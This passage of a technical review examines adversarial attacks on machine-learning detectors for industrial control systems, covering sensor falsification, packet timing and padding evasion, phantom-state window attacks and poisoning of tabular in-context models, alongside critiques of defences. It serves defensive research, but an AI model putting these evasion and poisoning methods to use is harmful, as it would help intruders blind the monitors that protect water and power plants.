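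The team also tried the attack on data from WADI, a water-distribution testbed at the same university. The attack worked better the more the attacker knew. The detector used 82 sensors and had a recall of 68%. An attacker who controlled only the sensors attached to one PLC, but knew the detector completely, cut recall to 12% by altering four sensors. Without that knowledge, the attacker cut it to 36%. An attacker who also couldn't read traffic beyond the one PLC cut it to 45%.

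Finally, the researchers ran the detector live on WADI and repeated five physical manipulations. The detector caught four of the five when the researchers did not hide them, and none when they disguised all the readings. Disguising the readings took about 5 milliseconds per step. The detector had learned from only 15 hours of normal data, and it raised two false alarms in seven hours without manipulations.

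Zizzo's team tested how few sensors an attacker would need to falsify to hide an attack. Their detector predicted each SWaT reading from the previous 100 seconds and added up the errors over time. Using 12 water-level and flow sensors, it caught 24 of 34 attacks (counting two back-to-back pairs as one attack each). The researchers could hide 23 of those 24 by falsifying 2.87 sensors on average. When the detector also monitored pumps and valves, 26 signals in all, it caught 29 attacks, and the researchers could hide 27 of them by falsifying 3.74 signals on average. These results assume a very strong attacker, with a complete copy of the detector and an accurate model of how the plant would behave for the rest of the attack.

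Erba's and Zizzo's experiments both assume that the attacker can rewrite the values that field devices report, as Ennaji and colleagues point out. They also assume that the attacker can do this for the detector alone, while the PLC still receives the true readings. Kravchik and Shabtai (2019), in *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, studied an attacker who can falsify only data that goes to both. This attack is much harder because the PLC acts on the false readings, so the same readings must cause physical damage and look normal to the detector. According to Zizzo and colleagues, Kravchik and Shabtai found no effective attack of this kind, even for an attacker with full knowledge of the detector and of the plant's future states. Such findings should be treated with caution, because *No Need to Know Physics* (2020) notes that the designers of one autoencoder detector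 weakened Erba's attacker to demonstrate robustness. Still, whether the detector and the PLC get their data from the same wire seems to matter a good deal.

### FEVA-ICS: fourteen detectors and one attack

These early studies each attacked a few designs, and their rules differed. FEVA-ICS, which Ghosh and colleagues published in June 2026, ran the same tests on 14 detectors, ten on SWaT and four on BATADAL. The detectors ranged from simple statistical classifiers to deep neural networks.

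The main attack, CorrShift, solves a version of the optimisation problem in the previous section for an attacker who learns only whether the detector raises an alarm. It processes the data in short batches, each covering one minute in SWaT. In each batch, it picks one sensor and adds a small constant, proportional to the range of that sensor's values, to all of its readings. It shifts the other sensors up or down depending on whether they normally rise or fall when the first one rises. It then submits the altered batch to the detector and counts the wrong answers. It repeats the process starting from other sensors and keeps the version that caused the most errors.

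The constant shift keeps the readings smooth within a batch, although they can jump slightly between batches. CorrShift also keeps every reading within its sensor's valid range and does not change the on/off states of pumps and valves. These rules make the altered data more believable than the output of an attack designed for images. However, the published algorithm shifts every sensor it is free to change, so the attacker has to control nearly all of them, whereas Erba's and Zizzo's attackers needed only a few.

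The table gives the results in per cent. The last column follows from the paper's accuracy and recall figures.

| Detector | Data | Precision before attack | Recall before attack | Recall under attack | Normal records flagged under attack |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random forest | SWaT | 90 | 98 | 0 | 100 |
| Support-vector machine | SWaT | 82 | 85 | 100 | 100 |
| Naive Bayes | SWaT | 43 | 85 | 0 | 43 |
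| One-class support-vector machine | SWaT | 97 | 69 | 0 | 86 |
| Decision tree | SWaT | 44 | 93 | 0 | 100 |
| Neural network with smoothing filter | SWaT | 96 | 85 | 98 | 37 |
| Recurrent autoencoder | SWaT | 58 | 80 | 0 | 100 |
| Deep neural network | SWaT | 63 | 70 | 0 | 99 |
| Convolutional network | SWaT | 99 | 99 | 0 | 100 |
| Naive Bayes, adversarially trained | SWaT | 43 | 85 | 0 | 100 |
| Decision tree | BATADAL | 16 | 51 | 0 | 100 |
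| Nearest neighbours | BATADAL | 25 | 55 | 37 | 100 |
| Kernel regression | BATADAL | 20 | 63 | 0 | 100 |
| Decision tree, adversarially trained | BATADAL | 12 | 59 | 37 | 75 |

Recall fell to zero or nearly zero in ten of the 14 detectors, including the convolutional network, which had classified 99.7% of the unaltered records correctly. A good score on clean data therefore did not indicate how well a detector would hold up. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) reports the same for eleven SWaT detectors whose training data had been contaminated.

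### Reading the table critically

The results in the last column are as bad as those in the recall column, but they are easy to miss because the paper reports accuracy instead. CorrShift uses the true label of every record to push attacks towards "normal" and normal operation towards "attack", so a detector with zero accuracy is silent during every attack and sounds the alarm at all other times. A control room would notice the constant alarms within minutes. A real attacker would probably choose either to hide an attack or to flood the operators with false alarms, so it makes sense to read the two columns as separate worst cases.

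Ghosh and colleagues single out two detectors as still somewhat robust under attack. One is the support-vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between normal and attack records. Under attack it had 100% recall and 12% precision. Since about 12% of SWaT's records are attacks, a detector that flagged every record would get the same scores. The support-vector machine was robust in the narrow sense that no altered attack got past it, but anyone able to slightly change the normal readings could make its alarms meaningless.

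CorrShift failed to hide attacks from the other detector, a neural network with a smoothing filter, whose recall rose from 85% to 98%. But the detector's false-alarm rate also rose, from about 0.5% to 37%. At one record a second, that increases the flagged time on a normal day from roughly 450 seconds to about 32,000, or nearly nine hours, so CorrShift succeeded as an alarm-flooding attack.

Several of the detectors performed poorly even before they were attacked. The decision tree on BATADAL had a precision of 16%, when flagging records at random would give about 10%. Its accuracy was 68%, while a detector that never raised an alarm would have scored about 90%. The naive Bayes classifier, which weighs each input separately, flagged about one in six normal SWaT records. The collapse of such weak detectors under attack adds little to the case against learned detection. The losses of the random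 forest, the convolutional network and perhaps the one-class support-vector machine matter more, because all three started with precision of 90% or more.

Even the convolutional network's alarms would be less reliable in a real plant, where attacks are rarer than in the test data. Its false-alarm rate on clean data was about 0.2%, so if one record in a thousand were an attack instead of one in eight, only about a third of its alarms would be true. Its F1 of nearly 0.99 is also surprisingly high for SWaT, where the best detector in Zizzo's comparison reached 0.873.

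Shuffling records before dividing them into training and test sets is a common cause of inflated scores. Readings taken a second apart are nearly identical, so the detector is tested on near-copies of its training data. Hoque, Sharif and colleagues measured the effect on a power-grid dataset in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026). A neural network that took recent history into account scored 0.99 with shuffled data and 0.87 when trained on earlier records and tested on later ones. It isn't clear whether anything like this happened in FEVA-ICS.

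### What the attacker was allowed to do

The benchmark lets the attacker query the detector as often as the attack requires. The roughly 54,600 attack records in SWaT make about 900 one-minute batches. To hide them all, the attacker would have to try some 25 starting sensors for each batch, which comes to over 20,000 submissions, each containing a minute of readings from an attack. In a plant, every failed submission would raise an alarm. An intruder also couldn't send 25 versions of the same minute and keep the best, because each minute of readings reaches the detector only once.

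The attack makes more sense for someone with a private copy of the detector. An attacker might steal the trained model, or buy the same product and train it on recorded data from the plant. They could then query the copy as often as they liked without alerting anyone. A benchmark can't measure how common such attackers are.

FEVA-ICS also includes attacks through a substitute model, which did much less damage. For the random forest on SWaT, the substitute matched the real detector's output on 98% of records, yet the altered data still left the forest's recall at about 71%, compared with zero under CorrShift. In a separate run, Ghosh and colleagues allowed changes to the attack records that were a hundred times larger, and recall stayed between 71% and 79%. A substitute that almost perfectly imitated the detector was therefore a poor guide to which attacks the detector would miss, at least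 for a random forest, whose score changes in steps rather than smoothly like a neural network's. Erba's attacks on WADI were also weaker without knowledge of the detector, leaving recall at 36% instead of 12%.

The benchmark also simplifies the attack by altering recorded data. Ghosh and colleagues place their attacker between the sensors and the PLCs, where false readings would also change what the PLCs do, but a recording can't include those changes. The difference might be slight with shifts this small, but Kravchik and Shabtai's failure to find an attack under similar conditions is a reason to run a live test.

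### Do different time windows stop the same attack?

If an attack that fools one detector also fools most others, buying a second product adds little protection. Ghosh and colleagues therefore tested whether data altered to fool one detector would also fool another. In three of the four pairings, most of it did. On SWaT, data that CorrShift had altered to fool the deep neural network also fooled the random forest 90% of the time. On BATADAL, data passed between the nearest-neighbour detector and the decision tree succeeded 74% of the time in one direction and 96% in the other.

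The exception was data made to attack a decision tree that summarises four consecutive readings. When the researchers gave this data to the convolutional network, which takes one reading at a time, the attack's success rate was only 0.1214. They conclude that attacks transfer poorly between detectors that handle time differently, and suggest combining such detectors as a defence.

The paper's conclusion rests on one pairing and a suspicious number. The success rate was 0.1214 for both CorrShift and a quite different, gradient-based attack, and 12.14% is also the share of attack records in SWaT. The convolutional network would have produced the same rate by calling every record normal, because it would have been wrong on exactly the attack records. In that case the transferred data would have hidden every attack, which is the opposite of what the paper concludes. The published rate is therefore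 consistent with both resistance and complete failure. Separate results for attack and normal records would show which occurred.

Erba's experiments give some evidence against the idea. The team made disguised BATADAL readings without reference to any particular detector, then tried them on a recurrent network that takes in eight time steps and a convolutional network that takes in two. Recall dropped for both, and the eight-step network did worse than the original autoencoder. However, all three detectors compared readings with a reconstruction of normal behaviour, so they may have been more alike than their time windows suggest.

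Small differences between detectors can expose a finely tuned attack. When Zizzo's team retrained its detector with the same design and data, 18 of the 23 attacks on water levels and flows that had evaded the old version also evaded the new one. With pumps and valves included, only 15 of 27 did. Three of the five attacks on levels and flows that the new detector caught had been designed only to stay just under the old one's threshold.

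*Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) deliberately uses such differences by running a detector that learns from past data beside one that uses a mathematical model of the plant. The paper assumes that the attacker knows nothing about the detector that learns from past data. The benefit might disappear if an attacker found out about that detector and designed readings to get past both.

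### Adversarial training and smoothing

The most common repair is adversarial training, which adds correctly labelled deceptive examples to the training data. FEVA-ICS includes two detectors trained this way, with discouraging results. The naive Bayes classifier still had zero recall under attack, and the share of normal records it flagged rose from 43% to 100%. The decision tree's recall on BATADAL rose from zero to 37%, but only 5% of its alarms were true. About 10% of the records were attacks, so a record picked at random was more likely to be an attack than one the tree had flagged. The nearest-neighbour detector, which had no such training, had the same recall under attack to four decimal places (0.3706), so some of the tree's apparent improvement may come from the BATADAL data rather than the training.

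Other studies report more success, usually against the same kind of attack used to train the detector. Anthi and colleagues added a fifth of their altered records to the training data and tested the classifiers on altered records made by the same method. F1 rose to 0.76 for the forest and 0.80 for the tree, although the tree improved significantly at only about 30% of the attack settings.

*ConfGuard* (2026), a study of software that predicts when machines will need maintenance, shows that attacks can succeed far more often when the attacker adapts to the defence. After adversarial training, an attack borrowed from another model succeeded 3.7% of the time, while one designed for the retrained model succeeded 48.5% of the time.

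Hoque's team tried the method on a simulated power grid, using deceptive examples that obeyed the equations of power flow. Recall under attack rose from 26% to 53%, so nearly half of the false readings still went undetected. Performance on clean data fell slightly.

The accuracy of up to 95% that Mustafa and colleagues report for detecting real attacks does not hold up. They trained three classifiers on normal SWaT data plus 112,480 altered attack records. Their random forest, with 88% accuracy and 100% recall, labelled every record normal and so missed all 53,900 attack records. Its recall was 100% because the paper computes recall on the normal records. The best classifier found 63% of the attack records without a false alarm, which would be respectable if the training examples had been independent of the test. But the researchers made the altered records from the same attack data that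 they later used for testing.

Erba and colleagues point out that there is also no obvious way to use adversarial training with detectors that learn only from normal operation, because these have no attack examples to which deceptive ones could be added. In other respects, these detectors suit plants best.

Smoothing is the other repair for which FEVA-ICS offers some evidence. The filter in front of the more resistant neural network replaces each reading with a weighted average of 101 readings, and Ghosh and colleagues suggest that this dampened the attack. This is plausible because CorrShift can change its offsets every 60 seconds, and the filter would blur them together. But such a filter lets slow changes through, so if an attacker held the same offset for ten minutes, most of it would pass. The benchmark used one batch length for all detectors on a dataset, so it can't show whether the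 filter would still protect the network if offsets were held longer. It also omits the obvious comparison with the same network without the filter.

### Checks based on physical laws

Learned detectors pick up whatever patterns are common in normal data. Engineers can instead check relationships that have to hold because of how the plant works, such as the balance of inflow and outflow in the previous section's water tank, or the absence of flow through a pump that is off. But someone has had to write and tune these checks for every plant.

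PIA, which Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues published in November 2026, uses a language model to write the checks. The model takes a description of the plant and a year of normal data, proposes checks, tests how often each one would raise a false alarm, and revises them. The finished detector is a fixed list of about twenty formulas that an engineer can read, and it runs without the language model. On BATADAL's test attacks, PIA with Claude Opus 5.5 had an F1 of 0.878, compared with 0.504 for the best of six statistical and learned detectors. Their precision was about the same, but PIA's recall was 87% against 35%.

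The paper's explanation for the difference is convincing. Water use varies a lot over a day, so a moderate false offset in one reading is small by comparison, and a learned detector tends to miss it. The pressure that a pump adds at a given flow hardly varies, so the same offset stands out. In one attack, the simulated intruder replayed old pressure readings at a pumping station. Each reading looked normal on its own, but the readings did not match live ones from a neighbouring station on the same intake pipe. The ordinary detectors' alarms were on for at most 17% of that attack, and PIA's for at least 95%.

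In another attack, the intruder altered a tank's level reading on its way to a controller, while the level reported to the control room stayed in its usual range. PIA and all the ordinary detectors flagged only a brief disturbance that made up less than a quarter of the attack. Checking measurements against a physical law doesn't help if all the measurements used in the check look normal.

The test covered only seven attacks in one simulated network. The data have also been public for years, so the language model may have been trained on them. Renaming all the signals and removing the plant description lowered F1 only to 0.858, which makes simple recall of published solutions less likely. A more important limitation is that the attackers in BATADAL did not know about PIA's checks. Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues argue that an attacker who did know would have to forge every reading that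 appears in a violated relationship, and that overlapping checks would spread the forgery far beyond the equipment under attack. They did not test this, but Zizzo's results give the argument some support, because hiding attacks that set off alarms on six or more signals required falsifying 5.63 sensors on average, compared with 1.4 for the rest.

Control-room software for power grids routinely checks whether all the meter readings fit a single possible state of the grid. An attacker who knows the grid's layout can pick a different possible state and calculate every false reading to match it, so the check finds nothing wrong. In the simulation by Hoque and colleagues, such an attack changed the check's error measure by about one part in a hundred trillion, which is computer rounding error.

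Hoque's team trained a random forest to recognise these consistent forgeries, and its average F1 over the two classes was 0.97. The score fell to 0.33 when they let an attacker search among physically possible states for ones that the forest classified as normal. Physical constraints narrowed the attacker's options, but some of the remaining states still evaded detection.

The team had more success checking whether a state was usual, rather than merely possible. In the simulations, the grid's normal states covered only a small part of the possible range. This held even when the load at each point followed its own cycle, apparently because the physics of power flow ties the whole grid together. A detector can learn that part of the range and measure how far the current state lies outside it. The rival method forecasts the next state and adds up the errors, much like the cumulative-sum detector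 on the water tank. An attacker can defeat it by changing the state slowly enough for the forecast to adapt.

On a simulated grid with 118 connection points, the check for unusual states caught every attack that shifted a voltage angle by 0.05 degrees or more per step. At 0.02 degrees, it caught 48% of attacks, while the forecast caught 14%. An attacker could still evade the check by coordinating false readings at many points so that the whole grid seemed to be in a familiar state.

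A physical check can also limit an attacker who knows all about it. *ConfGuard* compares a statistical outlier detector with a check on a quantity that the monitored machine constrains. The outlier detector was better against a fixed attack, stopping all the altered data while the physical check let 5.7% through. Against an attacker who knew its threshold, the outlier detector failed on 50% of the data from healthy machines, and nothing in its design limited how far the attacker could go. The study proves a limit in advance for the physical check, which was 4.6% on the study's data.

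## Laboratory tests of detectors that watch network traffic

An attacker has to falsify readings to hide from a process detector. Hiding from a network detector can be easier, because the attacker produces some of the traffic it analyses. In laboratory tests, simulated intruders evaded several learned detectors by delaying their packets slightly or making them longer. But some detectors that researchers moved to a different network failed just as badly on undisguised attacks.

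### What the detector measures and what the attacker controls

Network detectors usually work on summary statistics and rarely on whole messages. Other software first groups packets into flows. A flow is the traffic between two programs on two machines, identified by the two addresses, the two port numbers and the protocol. For each flow, or every few seconds of it, the software calculates features such as the number of packets, the total bytes and the average gap between packets. Some detectors also use protocol fields, such as the code that tells a PLC whether to read or write a value.

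*Evading ML Network Intrusion Detection Systems for Modbus TCP with Problem-Space Perturbations*, by Galli, Gambigliani Zoccoli and colleagues, describes how regular Modbus TCP traffic is in a plant. Control-room software uses this common industrial protocol to request the same values from the same devices on a fixed schedule, and each device answers. The protocol has no authentication or encryption, so anyone who reaches the network can send a command.

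An intruder on one machine controls the timing, length and content of the packets that machine sends, but not the other machines' replies or the delays the network adds. The intruder also cannot edit the detector's features directly, because the detection system calculates them on a separate computer. Some features can be changed in only one direction. For example, an attacker can easily send more bytes than a command needs, but not fewer.

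### Delayed and padded packets

Galli and colleagues tested how much an intruder could achieve within these limits, using data from an electrical substation simulated in software. The attacker controlled an outside computer, a control-room screen or a field device that answers requests. For each position, the team trained a decision tree, a random forest and a gradient-boosting model, which builds trees in sequence, each correcting earlier errors. The attacker knew that a learned detector was present, but not which features it used, and never found out whether an attempt had raised an alarm.

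The researchers altered recorded attack packets by either delaying each packet until just before the next one or adding empty bytes up to the protocol's limit of 260 bytes per message. They kept the packets in order and corrected the length fields, then recalculated the features from the altered recording. The table gives the range of recall across the three models, in per cent, when they altered every attack packet.

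| Attacker's position | Unaltered | Delayed | Padded | Delayed and padded |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Outside computer | 100 | 100 | 0–34 | 0–25 |
| Control-room screen | 78–84 | 18–27 | 42–79 | 20–82 |
| Field device | 91–95 | 0–2 | 0–11 | 27–62 |

Delays hid nearly all the activity of an attacker on a field device. They did not help the outside attacker, probably because traffic that crosses between networks already arrives at irregular times.

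Delaying and padding traffic together often made it easier to detect than doing only one. The decision tree flagged 2% of the field device's delayed traffic and 11% of its padded traffic, but 62% of the traffic with both changes. A likely reason is that the attacker was guessing, since one change can move a flow past a cut-off into the tree's "normal" region and a second can move it out again. Galli and colleagues suggest instead that the combination resembles ordinary variation, but this is less likely because such a resemblance should make the traffic harder to detect.

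The test data also inflate precision because they contain one attack flow for every 20 normal ones. When the attacker was on a control-room screen, the decision tree's precision on unaltered traffic was 84%. It would be about 10% if one flow in a thousand were an attack.

Nobody sent the altered packets to a real device. A recording can't show how a PLC would respond to a late or padded message, or whether it would accept the padding. The experiment therefore gives good evidence about the detectors and weaker evidence that the attacks would still work.

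### Phantom states

In October 2026, Ennaji and colleagues published an attack on time windows that uses timing more precisely. Their study used two-second windows. Suppose an attacker's connection sends four packets between 3.6 and 3.9 seconds after it starts. All four fall in the same window, which records a burst of four. If the attacker delays the last two until just after the four-second mark, the detector receives two windows with two packets each. The packets and their order are the same, but the features now describe a calmer connection than the real one. The researchers call this false record a phantom state.

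The attack moves only packets close enough to a window boundary, and never by more than the connection's timing normally varies. The attacker has to guess when the windows start and how long they are.

The team tested the attack on two public datasets of industrial and smart-device traffic, using a random forest, gradient boosting and a small neural network. With shifts of up to one second, evasion ranged from almost none to almost complete. In one dataset, no more than 1.4% of the windows that had been detected before the attack escaped detection for floods, scans or password guessing. For ransomware, 41% escaped with the neural network and about 6% with the other two models. In the second dataset, 79–96% of windows escaped for slow denial-of-service attacks, which tie up a server by holding connections open.

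The highest figures may overstate how often the attack fools the model. Shifting packets can leave a window empty, which gives the detector no record to classify. This counts as evasion in the main success rate, although the packets have only moved to a neighbouring window, which might still trigger an alarm. Ennaji and colleagues announce a second success rate that excludes empty windows, along with tests of an attacker who can only delay packets and of one who guesses the window length wrongly, but their results section includes none of these figures. It is unclear how much of the 96% came from fooling the model, or how well the attack works when the guess is wrong.

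### Which kinds of model fail worst

Raj, Bastian and colleagues (June 2026) argue in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* that the most accurate model can be the most fragile. Their study used 1.23 million flows from smart devices, covering normal traffic and eleven kinds of attack. On unaltered data, a random forest labelled 99.98% of flows correctly, and two neural networks about 99%.

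The team then changed every feature by up to a hundredth of a standard deviation. They used each neural network's gradient to choose the direction of the changes. A random forest has no gradient, so they tested it on the data made to fool the first network. Accuracy fell to 95.5% and 85.0% for the networks and to 26.8% for the forest. With a stronger attack and changes ten times larger, all three models had accuracies between 28% and 30%. Raj and colleagues recommend the first network, which they call convolutional, for real deployments.

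The forest's collapse may be weak evidence about real attacks. The forest's features included each flow's identifier and the time it took place, as recorded by the detector's clock, which a real attacker can't change. If the attacks in the dataset ran one at a time, as is common, the forest could have learned their schedule. That would explain both its near-perfect score and its collapse, because a slight shift in time would move a flow into the period of a different attack.

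The accuracy figure also covers twelve labels, so mistaking one attack for another counts as an error even though the detector would still raise an alarm. Normal flows made up 26.9% of the test data, almost the same as the forest's accuracy under attack. This could mean that the forest labelled nearly everything normal, but Raj and colleagues report that it also failed to recognise normal traffic. They concede that their changes would produce broken packets.

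The study is weak evidence about convolutional networks in general, because the one it recommends has no convolutional layers. The models also ranked differently in other experiments. In the phantom-state tests, the neural network was usually the easiest to fool, and in FEVA-ICS a convolutional network missed every altered attack. There is no good evidence that one family of models is safest against every attack, although it makes sense that trees are brittle, since a tiny change can move a flow past a cut-off.

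Many of these studies also don't compare attacks with random changes, but Nassiri et al. do. With the largest changes they tried on one dataset, an optimised attack fooled a model called TabICL only 0.6 percentage points more often than random noise of the same size. TabICL was so sensitive to any disturbance that optimising the changes hardly mattered. On another dataset, optimised changes fooled gradient-boosted trees 65% of the time, while noise fooled them 26% of the time.

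### Failure under attack and failure on a new network

A detector can also fail because traffic differs from its training data for ordinary reasons. In *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (September 2026), Atif and Ali measured both kinds of failure in the same two models. They tested XGBoost, a widely used gradient-boosting program, and RoBERTa, a small language model that received each flow as a line of text listing its features and their values.

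The data came from two networks, one built in Australia and one in Canada, with the same features calculated for both. Half the flows in each test were attacks. To simulate evasion, the researchers moved the features of each attack flow part of the way towards those of the average normal flow. They kept packet counts as whole numbers and left features such as the protocol unchanged. The simulated attacker knows what normal traffic looks like but doesn't optimise against the model.

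The table gives the results in per cent. Some figures are derived from other scores that Atif and Ali report. The evasion row shows each model's result at the most damaging setting, excluding an extreme setting that made all the attack flows identical.

| Test | XGBoost: recall | XGBoost: false-alarm rate | RoBERTa: recall | RoBERTa: false-alarm rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Same network (Australian) | 99.9 | 0.6 | 99.6 | 0.8 |
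| Same network, with evasion | 45 | 0.6 | 81 | 0.8 |
| Trained on Australian data, tested on Canadian | 87 | 27 | 87 | 78 |
| Trained on Canadian data, tested on Australian | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Moving to a new network hurt the language model's performance much more than evasion did. For XGBoost, which of the two did more harm depended on the direction of the move. XGBoost missed more than half of the attacks under evasion, and nearly all of them when it was moved from the Canadian network to the Australian one.

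Evasion caused only missed attacks, because the attacker did not alter normal traffic, whereas the move to the Canadian network mainly caused false alarms. RoBERTa flagged more than three-quarters of normal flows there. Its F1 score was 0.658, slightly below the 0.667 that a detector flagging every flow would have scored.

Atif and Ali suggest a reason for the difference between the two directions. Many attacks in the Canadian data are floods, so a model trained there may learn that heavy traffic means an attack. That rule would miss the Australian attacks, which are quieter. Atif and Ali did not check this explanation by measuring recall for each type of attack.

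The tests did show how easily a model can learn the wrong thing. In the Australian data, different machines produced the normal and the malicious traffic, and a counter in each packet partly reveals which operating system sent it. A model can therefore get excellent scores by recognising the machine instead of the attack. The researchers removed suspicious features in three stages. XGBoost's F1 on the Canadian network went from 0.05 to 0.03 and then to 0.81, but its F1 on its own network stayed at about 0.997 throughout, so that score could not be used to tell which version would work elsewhere.

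The choice of features also weakens the study's comparison of the two models. Atif and Ali chose the final set because it gave XGBoost the best result on the Canadian network, then compared XGBoost with RoBERTa on the same network, so XGBoost's advantage there may partly come from that choice. They also trained RoBERTa only once for each test, so its figures could be partly due to luck.

The experiment doesn't show how large either failure would be at a plant. The two networks had almost no types of attack in common, so the test combined a new network with new attacks. A detector trained on a plant's own traffic would probably face smaller changes, such as a replaced controller. But Atif and Ali cite a study by Bui, Boffa and colleagues in which a language model's accuracy still fell from 98% to 79% when it was tested on new attacks on the same network. An attacker who optimised against the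 model could also probably do better than the one in the experiment, if real packets could produce the required features.

### Poisoned training data

Poisoning threatens both process detectors and network detectors. The simplest form is label flipping, in which the attacker marks attacks as normal or normal operation as attacks. Moradpoor, Abah and colleagues at Edinburgh Napier University tested it on a simulated water-treatment process in *Adversarial Attacks on Supervised Energy-Based Anomaly Detection in Clean Water Systems* (2025). They trained two fairly simple classifiers on 96,000 records of temperature, tank level, water flow and pump voltage, about half of them from attacks. They then flipped between 10% and 70% of the labels.

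When the researchers flipped the labels of randomly chosen records, performance began to fall only after about half the labels were wrong. This is expected, because up to that point most examples of any situation still have the right label. Past that point, the classifier learns the reversed labels. Performance fell sooner when they flipped the records farthest from the classifier's dividing line, which are the clearest examples of each class. In that case, missed attacks increased faster than false alarms.

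The study's exact counts are less reliable. Moradpoor and colleagues report that randomly flipping labels raised the number of attacks one classifier missed from 12 to 11,993, but they don't say what share of labels they flipped. The test data contained 12,007 attack records and 11,993 normal ones, so the reported 11,993 may be the number of normal records the classifier got wrong.

Randomly flipping labels does not seem very practical, since anyone who can relabel half of a plant's training data already has deep access. It also can't affect detectors that learn only from normal operation, because they use no labels. To poison these detectors, an attacker has to get misleading readings into the training data. Kravchik and others, cited by Moradpoor and colleagues, poisoned neural-network detectors using data from the SWaT plant.

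Poisoning can require much less access when a model learns from examples supplied at run time. Developers train such a model once on many tables. An operator then gives it some labelled flows along with the new ones, and the model uses the labelled flows to classify the new ones without further training. In November 2026, Nassiri et al. tested two such models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, with 2,000 labelled flows as examples.

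The researchers altered only ten of the examples, setting certain features to ten standard deviations above the average and labelling the flows normal. When attack flows had the same extreme values, TabPFN-2.5 classified 96% of them as normal on one dataset, and TabICL classified 99.7% as normal. On a second dataset, both models classified at least 99.7% as normal. The models still classified more than 99% of traffic without these values correctly, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem.

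Cruder poisoning had much less effect. With 10% of labels flipped, both models remained more than 99% accurate on the first dataset. At 20%, TabICL fell to 88% while TabPFN-2.5 stayed at 99%. Trying to mislead the models by choosing which genuine, correctly labelled flows to include had no consistent effect.

The successful attack requires someone to insert the marked examples and later send traffic with the same extreme values. A simple check for values far outside the usual range would probably catch this marker. The study can't show that conventional models are safer. XGBoost was unaffected, but the researchers had trained it on clean data, and they cite other work that successfully planted such triggers in XGBoost. An operator who uses run-time examples should at least control who can add or relabel them, as Nassiri et al. recommend.

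### Defences and their costs

Adversarial training is the most commonly proposed defence for network detectors too. It added false alarms in some process detectors, and it lengthens training because the developer has to search repeatedly for the most damaging change within a set limit. None of the network studies above measured its benefits or drawbacks.

Ennaji and colleagues doubt that retraining alone would stop their timing attack, because the distortion arises when software sorts packets into windows, before the data reaches the model. Shifting the window boundaries at random might be a more direct fix, but they didn't test it.

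Evidence is also lacking for ensembles, which combine several models. Raj and colleagues suggested combining their two neural networks because the networks failed on different kinds of traffic, but they did not test this. Their results give reason for caution, because data made to fool one network also fooled the random forest.

An ensemble's recall and false-alarm rate depend on how it combines the alarms. Suppose two detectors each have 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, and make their mistakes independently. If an alarm from either one counts, recall rises to 99%, but the false-alarm rate doubles to about 2%. An attack that fools both detectors removes that gain in recall and leaves the extra false alarms. If both have to agree, the false-alarm rate falls to 0.01% and recall to 81%. Speed can also be a problem. In Atif and Ali's tests, XGBoost classified flows about 5,800 times as fast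 as RoBERTa, which classified at most a few hundred a second.

Another approach adds a second detector that looks for signs of deliberate alteration. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bunzel and Siwakoti, July 2026) tested two such detectors against an attack called PANDA. PANDA turns 235 packets into a square image with one row per packet. It uses a method from image recognition to alter the part of the image that records the gaps between packets, then converts the image back into packets.

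The first add-on checks whether the main detector's reconstruction errors are concentrated in the timing part of the image. It caught all but 111 of 39,058 altered samples and wrongly flagged two of 39,058 unaltered ones. However, it caught only about a quarter of the altered samples in scans involving one smart light bulb. The second add-on examines the timing data with its own small autoencoder. It caught 1,323 of 1,342 altered samples, with one false alarm.

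These scores do not show that either add-on would stop an attack that otherwise gets through, because the attack mostly stopped working once the researchers saved it as packets. Packet times must be whole microseconds and cannot go backwards, and rounding them undid most of the alteration. They therefore tested the first add-on with altered images that could not survive as network traffic. They tested the second on saved packets, but the main detector's error on such packets had returned almost to its original level, so the detector would probably have flagged most of them without the add-on.

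Ennaji and colleagues tested four simpler checks on packet timing. One compares the gaps between packets with the connection's usual variation, and more than 91% of the altered traffic passed it. Another looks for drift between the expected and actual times of packets. It caught 8% of the altered traffic when the attacker could shift packets by up to a tenth of a second, and 66% when the limit was a full second. An attacker who used larger shifts for a stronger effect would therefore be more likely to be caught. The researchers give no false-alarm rates for the checks, so it is unknown how many false alarms a control room would have to handle.

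Of these defences, only the check on packet gaps was tested against an attack designed to stay within its limit, and that attack nearly always got past it. Bunzel and Siwakoti assumed the attacker did not know about their add-ons. They acknowledge that an attacker who did could alter other packet fields or optimise against the add-ons directly.

### Are the simulated attackers realistic?

Critics argue that much of this research gives the attacker abilities that no intruder would have. Apruzzese, who later co-wrote "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", worked with colleagues to list what an attacker would need in practice. Ennaji and colleagues summarise that list as showing that many studies let the attacker read or change the detector's features, which is rarely possible in a real network.

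*Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* makes the same criticism of research on defences. If the altered flows in a test could never exist, catching them is little evidence that a defence works. The paper also cites Microsoft researchers' interviews with 28 organisations about the difficulty of applying academic work of this kind.

The criticism applies to several of the experiments here. Raj and colleagues, Atif and Ali, and Nassiri et al. all altered features directly in their evasion tests. Bunzel and Siwakoti's result is perhaps the best support for the critics, because an attack that succeeded on features lost most of its effect in packets. Query-based attacks can also need implausibly many attempts. Ennaji and colleagues ran one for comparison, and it needed 29,120 queries to hide the backdoor traffic in one dataset and 328,870 to hide a flood.

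Other researchers have responded by altering packets instead of features. Ennaji and colleagues review several such studies, mostly on office or smart-device networks. One attack, TANTRA, records a network's normal traffic and re-times attack packets to match it. It evaded three detectors 99.99% of the time on average, without querying them. Tan and colleagues used software that altered packets as they left the attacker's machine, and it evaded most of the classifiers tested at least 64% of the time.

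Galli and colleagues apply this approach to an industrial protocol, with a weak attacker. It computes no gradients, gets no feedback and doesn't know the features used for detection, yet adding simple delays from inside the network cut recall to between 0% and 27%. If the result holds outside the simulation, the critics are right that real attackers don't compute gradients, but operators can take little comfort from that, because attackers wouldn't need gradients to evade detection.

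Galli and colleagues edited recordings from a simulated substation, and Ennaji and colleagues also used recorded traffic. In neither study did a physical controller have to carry out the altered commands. The live experiment that Erba's team ran on the WADI water testbed is the closest model for a better test. A similar test for network detectors would also have to hide the alarms from the attacker.

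## Tests of language models that triage security alerts

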